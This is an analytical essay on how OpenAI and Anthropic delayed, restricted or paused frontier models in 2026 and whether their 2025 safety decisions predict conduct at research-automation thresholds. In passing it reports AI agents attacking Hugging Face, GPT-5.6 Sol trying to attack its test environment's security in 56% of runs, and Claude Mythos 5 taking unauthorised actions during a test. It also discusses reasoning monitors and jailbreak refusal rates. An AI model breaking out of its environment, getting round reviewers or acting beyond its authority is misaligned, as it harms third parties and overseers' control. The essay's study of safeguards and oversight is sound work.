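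A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required this monitoring only in evaluations and reinforcement learning.

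Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI did not say how much the delay cost in money or lost sales.

OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale and moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but many workloads were still paused.

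OpenAI's written rules explain only part of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework, which does require OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But in early August OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it had no rule for doubtful cases. It took precautions anyway, as it had with ChatGPT agent. The framework also didn't require the earlier two-week stop, which was a reaction to the attack.

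The halt rule never visibly delayed a model that OpenAI had already rated Critical. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it had already restarted the large run and judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had left the Critical standard unwritten in April 2025, and worked out much of what the standard would require during the weeks Astra was on hold.

OpenAI's stated reason for restarting the large run also differed somewhat from its reason for holding it. On 18 August it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended. In September it said it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. The same announcement included encouraging test results for Astra, but none for the future versions that the held-back runs were meant to produce.

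### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI never confirmed that its models had crossed the High threshold in biology, but it went from doubt to a firm finding about Astra's hacking in only 25 days. Hacking is easier to test because a model can attack a real browser on an isolated computer without hurting anyone.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a version with 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it found a way to take over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

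OpenAI's case for release therefore rested on its safeguards, which had to stop criminals from using Astra to attack others and stop Astra from launching an attack on its own. To deter misuse by criminals, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account bans to deal with the other 8.5%. It also gave the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

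For the second danger, OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and let them find a way to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal to let it take an action.

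These are large improvements, and they concern the behaviour that had just caused real harm. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI had trained Astra particularly to respect security restrictions and stay within its authority, so it should do best on tests of those behaviours. OpenAI also deployed monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised.

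The monitors can interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security. A ChatGPT user may then have to approve the action, while a task sent through another company's software stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the access limits will prevent some government agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

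### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several steps that some news accounts conflated. The best known was a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which it had decided were not yet good enough for the next generation of models.

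Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if its progress by January is not good enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers only pretraining, and the rest of the company's research and development continues.

Anthropic had also recently stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This delayed some launches and tested the company more than the release of Opus 4 did, when the classifiers were ready in advance.

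In a third step, Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Amodei. Of Anthropic's measures in 2026, this one most directly addresses the danger of automated research. It is also the one outsiders know least about, and the passage that CyberScoop quotes does not name the model or give dates.

The fourth step is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves the capabilities of later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small start towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

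Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, following an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had also spread over the weekend, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

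Reassigning staff may slow Anthropic's capabilities work more than the six-week delay, because a delayed training run can catch up, but people who work on security for a year don't spend that year on capabilities. In the preceding months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to indefinite work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

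Anthropic's current policy did not clearly require any of these steps. The November delay follows the logic of the company's 2025 policy, which tied further training to security, but Anthropic itself chose the standard and will decide whether it has met it.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

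The model simulates AI progress through effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how to estimate the effective compute needed for AI to replace a leading company's software engineers. The researchers' preferred method starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, the remainder is one. After one doubling the remainder is two, and programmers work three times as fast.

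The group can judge a policy by comparing when an ability arrives in the simulation with and without that policy. The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better algorithms in December, and the January run can use them. By this estimate, the 42-day delay postpones dangerous abilities by only about two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length.

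In the same modelling, the 14-day wait matters more than a six-week delay. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effects add up. It also keeps the newest model out of the work that would produce the next one.

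*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to look further ahead, and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

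The exact numbers are not very reliable. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's evidence about Anthropic had sharply changed their forecasts. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027. In August, the most aggressive forecaster among them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. A model whose main output can change that much in three months is not precise enough to reliably separate an estimate of two days from one of five. Still, the reason for the small effect is simple and would hold in most models in which research continues during the delay.

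Two to three days is a fair measure of how much the delay slows AI progress, but the estimate also leaves out how much safer the next model will be, which is much of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, that protects the new model from the day its training starts, even if the delay sets the model back only three days.

### Compared with the 2025 releases

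| Case | Place on the scale of responses | Length | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (2025) | Safeguards and release | No announced delay | Probably at Anthropic; at OpenAI it was a judgement |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted release, with internal use | Four months | No |
| OpenAI's stop in reinforcement learning | Between a delay and a pause | Two weeks | No |
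| OpenAI's largest planned run | Pause | Until 28 August | Not clearly |
| Release of Astra | Delay, then release with safeguards and restricted hacking abilities | Several weeks | Yes, once OpenAI rated the model Critical |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Delay that the company may extend | At least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic's general releases | Pause | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Not clearly |
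| Anthropic's research use of new models | Delay | 14 days for each model | No |

Both companies went further in 2026 than in 2025, but OpenAI saw continuity. When it announced its doubts about Astra, it cited its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025 and wrote that it was "applying the same principle here". The two cases are similar because in both OpenAI acted before it was sure, strengthened its safeguards and then released the model.

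Unlike in 2025, the safeguards were not ready in 2026. In August, OpenAI's research systems did not meet the standard the company now thought necessary, and in November, Anthropic's classifiers did not meet Anthropic's own standard. Both companies then restricted or delayed a model, which counts in their favour. OpenAI also had evidence of a real attack on another company, whereas in 2025 no one had used its models to build a biological weapon.

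### Research continued throughout

The developers do not claim to have stopped AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and that progress would still seem fast. In November he rejected a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

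Amodei also admits a tension in this strategy. Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices if it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. He is less critical of the company's record, finding that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

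A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic gives up almost nothing by delaying pretraining. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power for their later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic hasn't published its original schedule, so outsiders can't rule this out. Jacob Young replied that the announcement was so public that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. RogerDearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers to safety work, which would be a large sacrifice to make for a pretence.

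Anthropic has also given staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to an employee's. These staff may be able to see whether Anthropic used computing power set aside for pretraining on other research.

Lifland considers the delay far too short, even if it is sincere. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume, slowly, only if that failed. It disagrees with Amodei mostly about how hard the problem is. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could make a big difference, while Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China.

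Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what to restrict. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, but he prefers blocking a model's training or deployment until its safeguards match its abilities, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on computing power. Such a limit would slow the research itself, which none of the 2026 measures did for long.

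## Whether the 2025 cases predict conduct at research-automation thresholds

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that their models had crossed a biological threshold, so they added safeguards and released the models. Someone who expects the same care with AI that automates AI research is relying on four premises:

1. The developers followed their written rules in 2025.
2. Doing so was costly enough to reveal their priorities.
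3. Research automation gives them the same kind of choice.
4. The rules and incentives of 2025 still hold.

The inference depends on all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. The premises also differ a lot in strength.

### Did the developers follow their rules?

In the 2025 biological-risk cases, Anthropic applied the protections its policy required, and OpenAI applied safeguards although it had no rule for doubtful cases.

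Critics object that Anthropic changed some of its rules shortly before it had to meet them. It narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch, and it had already dropped its promise to define ASL-4 first. When the journalist Lovely (2025) asked about that promise for *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy did not contain.

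Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic probably broke its security standard as well. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that because Anthropic keeps its model weights on other companies' computers, the weights can be no safer than those companies make them. He reads Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies as covering espionage teams at those companies, and doubts that Anthropic could stop them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections extend to cloud environments too, but said he could not discuss particular partners. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing Anthropic's security arrangements with those partners.

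Anthropic's spokesperson defended the amendments by telling Lovely that the company can't simply change the policy at any time, because the board has to approve each change. That is true, and it means Anthropic could amend its rules and still be following them. But it also makes past compliance less useful for prediction, because a developer that can revise a rule the week before a launch will nearly always comply with the rule in force at launch. The 2025 record is decent evidence that these companies will follow the rules in force at the time, but weak evidence of what those rules will be.

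### Was the caution expensive?

An action reveals a company's priorities only if a company with different priorities would probably have acted differently. The 2025 safeguards don't clearly meet this standard. They used some computing power and frustrated some biologists, but both companies could still sell their models to almost everyone. The safeguards later came to need less computing, and Anthropic reports that its next generation of classifiers adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model.

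Caution can also help a company recruit. In his November essay, Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then usually become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, even a company with little concern for safety would have a reason to adopt practices like these, particularly if they are cheap.

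The best reply is that both companies applied safeguards when they had good excuses not to. Opus 4's uplift score was below Anthropic's limit, and gpt-5-thinking was hardly more capable in biology than o3. Anthropic had also started building its protections before any of its models needed them, when it could not know how much the work would cost or whether it would succeed. Preparing early is a sign of a company's priorities, even though it makes the later decision look easy.

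So the premise is true for small sacrifices. In 2025 both companies showed that they would make modest and fairly predictable sacrifices for safety when the evidence was unclear, but neither had to show whether it would give up months of its lead.

### Is it the same kind of choice?

Decisions at research-automation thresholds resemble the 2025 biological-risk decisions. The same executives decide, using similarly ambiguous evidence, and they can again prepare protections in advance. Monitoring for a company's own AI agents takes time to build, just as the biological classifiers did. Anthropic's early sabotage reports suggest that the company has kept preparing in advance.

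But companies gave up little by blocking help with weapons. Keeping automated research safe may require them to slow the work they most want to do, which nothing in the 2025 cases required.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, considers Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold worthwhile but argues that none of them addresses the central danger, a rapid gain in capability from AI that improves AI. If so, someone could correctly predict from the 2025 cases that Anthropic will carry out its plans and still know little about whether it will be safe.

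A company protects its reputation because it expects to need it later, so it has less reason to do so if it thinks the race is nearly over. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay, Afterimage argues that Amodei would not fake a pause now, because Anthropic would lose people's trust for a very minor gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. Both companies expected many more launches when biological safeguards came up, whereas a research-automation threshold may come up near the end of the race.

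This argument would be stronger if companies knew when AI research would be fully automated. Forecasts of that date have moved by years within a few months, so a company that gave up its reputation early could regret it. The incentive to behave well probably weakens gradually, which makes the 2025 cases a worse guide to conduct as more AI research is automated.

### Do the rules and incentives still hold?

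Anthropic's 2025 rules do not predict its conduct at these thresholds, because in February 2026 it dropped both its promise to pause and its default for doubtful cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception for competitors grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exception, and version 3.0 made stronger protections depend on what rivals do from the start, unless Anthropic has a clear lead.

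Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case at its research threshold. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that version 3.0 never requires Anthropic to hold a release until it has met a condition. He also fears that the company will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, since no rule requires it to.

OpenAI's rules have changed less, so the premise is roughly true of them, but they give little guidance on most of the decisions OpenAI will face below the Critical level.

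Incentives have moved in both directions. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose website listed 1,386 signatories. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research and that each is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed. The statement is unusually direct evidence on incentives because the signatories feel the pressure themselves and some of them make the decisions.

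However, restraint has become more popular. Lotz notes that power is about to shift in Washington, where calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. A company in that position has good reason to make short, well-publicised pauses, but much less reason to make a long one.

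The old promise to pause may never have predicted much anyway. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause.

Later events support that argument. In November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that its research threshold had been met, and the declaration triggered few automatic consequences. Anthropic would have found that declaration harder to make under rules that required a halt. The change of rules seems to have made Anthropic more willing to say that a threshold has been crossed and less obliged to act when it has. Predictions based on the 2025 cases should therefore treat the declaration and the response separately.

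### Three readings of 2025

People can accept all the facts about 2025 and still draw different lessons from them.

It is encouraging that both companies applied safeguards before they were certain their models were dangerous. Safety advocates had asked for this because proof of the danger might come only after a biological attack. A less careful developer could have defended the conclusion that the models were not dangerous. If this caution is a habit, the companies should show it again when nobody can say exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

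The 2025 cases can be read as discouraging because no threshold stopped a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 while it was still patching a jailbreak that beat every layer of its safeguards. Those who take this view usually see 2025 as part of a longer pattern. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ruben Bloom recalls that Anthropic employees said in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI. He says that when it did, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to worry less, and that Anthropic then weakened the policy too. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

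The 2025 cases don't help predict conduct at research-automation thresholds. The biological-risk safeguards were ready, so nobody learned what the companies would have done if they hadn't been. Anthropic wrote that its approach let it develop and refine the protections "before we needed them".

Under their own rules, the companies were supposed to release a model if it had adequate safeguards. The three releases therefore don't support the discouraging reading, that a threshold would fail to stop a release when it should. The encouraging reading is also mistaken if it relies on a release with safeguards as evidence that the company would have held the model back without them. The two readings concern separate questions, and putting numbers on them makes the difference clear.

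### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 200 developers all have safeguards ready for a worrying model. Half would be willing to pause if their safeguards were not ready, and half would not. The figures are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 are willing to pause and 100 are not. Of the willing developers, 95 add the safeguards and deploy, while the other five hold the model back anyway. Of the unwilling ones, 80 also add the safeguards and deploy, because the safeguards are cheap and good for their reputation, and the other 20 don't add them. If an observer sees a developer add safeguards and deploy, the chance that it is a willing one is 95/(95 + 80), or about 54%. The chance was 50% before the observation, so the observer has learned almost nothing about whether this developer would pause.

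The 200 developers can instead be divided into 100 that take safeguards seriously and 100 that don't. Again, 95 of the serious ones add the safeguards and deploy. Perhaps only 30 of the others do, since most would take any reasonable excuse to skip the safeguards, and 2025 offered such excuses. A developer that adds the safeguards and deploys then has a 95/125, or 76%, chance of being serious.

The same behaviour is therefore fairly good evidence on one question and nearly worthless on the other. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently the two groups would have behaved, and readers can substitute their own figures. Someone who thinks willing developers are hesitant by nature might estimate that only 85 of them would deploy, compared with 95 of the unwilling. The release would then slightly lower the chance that the developer is willing, to 47%. Only quite extreme assumptions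 would produce a large change in either direction.

### Why three releases are not three observations

Repeating the calculation for each of the three releases would overstate the chances, because it treats the releases as independent. The chance would rise from 50% to 97% on the question of seriousness, and to 63% on the question of willingness to pause.

The 2025 cases involve only two companies. The release of Opus 4 is evidence mainly about Anthropic, so it counts for less in predicting what OpenAI will do. OpenAI's two releases came three weeks apart and used largely the same safeguards. Even a fairly careless company would probably have kept those safeguards for GPT-5 after building them for ChatGPT agent. If a serious developer would keep them 98% of the time and a careless one 90%, the second release raises the chance that OpenAI is serious only from 76% to about 78%.

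The companies also influenced each other. Anthropic published the first safety framework and others followed, and it had publicly activated ASL-3 two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. OpenAI might have looked careless if it had done less. Both companies also had similar evidence, from tests that could no longer rule out a danger but could not confirm it either. Most importantly, the safeguards were ready in all three cases, so the rules for pausing were never tested, and more releases with safeguards ready would not test them either.

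### What each reading implied about 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test. The table lists what someone holding each view in 2025 should have expected, but these expectations were reconstructed after the events.

| Question | Encouraging reading | Discouraging reading | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic do when it can barely rule out its research threshold? | Treats it as crossed | Finds that it is not crossed | Found that it was not crossed, but wrote extra reports | Discouraging |
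| Do the rules survive as the threshold gets near? | Yes | No, they loosen | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause; OpenAI kept its framework | Discouraging for Anthropic |
| Does a developer act on an unproven hacking danger? | Yes | Only if forced | OpenAI restricted Astra while still unsure | Encouraging |
| What happens when protections are not ready? | The developer holds work back | It goes ahead | Both companies delayed or stopped some work | Encouraging |
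| When does a developer declare a research threshold crossed? | Early | When it costs little | Anthropic acted on a forecast, at little immediate cost | Neither |
| Does AI research itself stop for long? | Yes, if protections lag | No | Research continued | Discouraging |

The total depends on which questions were chosen, so the pattern matters more. The encouraging reading predicted conduct well when the danger was hacking or when a company found its own protections inadequate. The discouraging reading was more accurate about the research thresholds themselves and about whether research would stop.

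The delays count against the strong claim that these companies never hold anything back. Nolan reports another delay besides the best-known cases. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In April, Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

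But both companies' summer pauses followed incidents. The commentator Roon, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses and asked the companies to act before anything went wrong next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Adler's criticism also applies to forecasting, because a company's past case-by-case decisions are a weaker guide to its future conduct than a rule it reliably follows.

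The view that the 2025 cases are uninformative fits the events of 2026 well, partly because it supported only one firm prediction, that a developer with protections ready would add a label and release the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra. On the other questions, the view implied that new circumstances would matter more than the 2025 record, and they did. No one could have predicted from the biological releases that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, or that the attack would lead to a two-week stop in training.

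A simple account of incentives explains the mixture better than any of the three. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposes that AI turns out well 80% of the time if a careful company builds it quickly, but 60% of the time if somebody else does. A careful company that believed this would not stop alone, because stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%. It would ask everyone to slow down and keep pace with the others in the meantime. It could still accept delays shorter than its lead.

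Both companies behaved much like this in 2026, with delays of weeks in a race where the leaders are months apart. The weak point is a company's belief that it is the careful developer, because every developer can believe this about itself, in which case none of them stops.

### Forecasts from before the events

Forecasts published in advance are a fairer test than those reconstructed afterward. In February 2024 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that voluntary rules work until companies get close to human-level AI and competitive pressure takes over. Two years later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, citing its competitors. The forecast was right about the rules but less accurate about conduct, because both companies later accepted delays that no rule clearly required.

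Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, suggested there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would someday force it to pause. Habryka then set up a prediction market on the question, which according to Mowshowitz stood at about 0% in April 2026. Anthropic has since paused some work, but by choice, so the market has been right so far in the narrow sense that the commitments have not forced a pause.

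In the same essay, Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to release models almost regardless of the available protections, and promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever made a long and costly pause. Anthropic's pauses since then are partial evidence against his prediction. Six weeks is probably too short to count as long, but Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, a pause that could become both long and costly.

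In Mowshowitz's reading, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, did not think Anthropic should slow down merely because it couldn't prevent the theft of its weights, even if a model dramatically accelerated AI research. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining largely to protect its weights better. The delay is consistent with Karnofsky's position, since he objected to binding promises and did not rule out every delay, but it showed more restraint than most readers of version 3.0 would have predicted.

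Mowshowitz also had more hope that a company would take a stand when it faced a decision than that it would keep a promise to take one later. This expectation was more accurate, since most of the 2026 restrictions were stands that companies took at the time of decision.

### The purpose of a threshold and its wording

In August 2026 Mowshowitz offered a more general rule for predicting developers' conduct, which is to take their safety documents seriously but not literally. Mowshowitz expects developers to get around a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly. He also expects them to treat a model that is technically below the threshold as if it had crossed, if it is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to catch.

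Mowshowitz's view fits several cases that a literal reading does not. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its policy had no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure the model was Critical. Both cases came before Mowshowitz wrote and helped to form the view, so they can't confirm it. The later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's delays in November served the purpose of its research threshold, though the text did not clearly require them. But in September, OpenAI relied on test scores when it rated GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement, although data on its own researchers left room for doubt.

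The rule also depends on who decides what seems harmless. A developer that relies on AI for its own research has a strong motive to judge that crossing the research-automation threshold is harmless, and the people making that judgement may be sincere. Mowshowitz's prediction could therefore be correct about both biological-risk and research-automation thresholds, but much less reassuring about research automation.

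Mowshowitz disapproves of the practice and wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and to accept some real drawbacks from doing so. Otherwise nobody outside the company can tell a reasonable exception from an excuse. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought in August that both companies had made mostly good decisions about what to release and when.

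### The most informative observation

The most useful evidence would come from a developer that declares a research-automation threshold crossed before the required protections are ready. One such case would be much stronger evidence than all three 2025 releases together, because a willing developer and an unwilling one would behave very differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a willing developer would pause 80% of the time and an unwilling one 10%. A pause would then raise the probability that the developer is willing from the 54% supported by the 2025 releases to about 90%, while carrying on would lower it to about 21%.

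Anthropic came close in November 2026. In February, when it published its first safety roadmap, it expected that automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027 and that it would have met most of the roadmap's goals by then. Mowshowitz lists the target dates, including 1 January 2027 for moving towards full monitoring of internal AI development and 1 July 2027 for a broad improvement in security. On 10 November, before either date, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. Twenty days later Amodei disclosed that the company's alignment and security had fallen short of what it wanted for the next generation of models, and that it had delayed pretraining.

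That is still not a clean test. Anthropic had promised to pursue the goals in its roadmap, but not to stop if the threshold came first. It chose the higher standard and did not publish it in advance. Its existing models also kept working on AI research during the delay. A willing developer might have done the same because it judged the remaining risk to be low, but so might an unwilling one that could tolerate a six-week delay.

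OpenAI's rules could produce a clearer test of its conduct, but only if it rated a model Critical before the safeguards were ready. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, it had already judged its safeguards sufficient, so the rating did not require any further decision.

A company can also avoid the test by not declaring the threshold crossed until it is ready, so the absence of such a case offers little reassurance. A declaration by outside evaluators with access to internal models would be more informative, because the company would not choose its timing. The evaluators would need to watch whether the company stops using the model for its own research and doesn't resume until the missing protections are in place.
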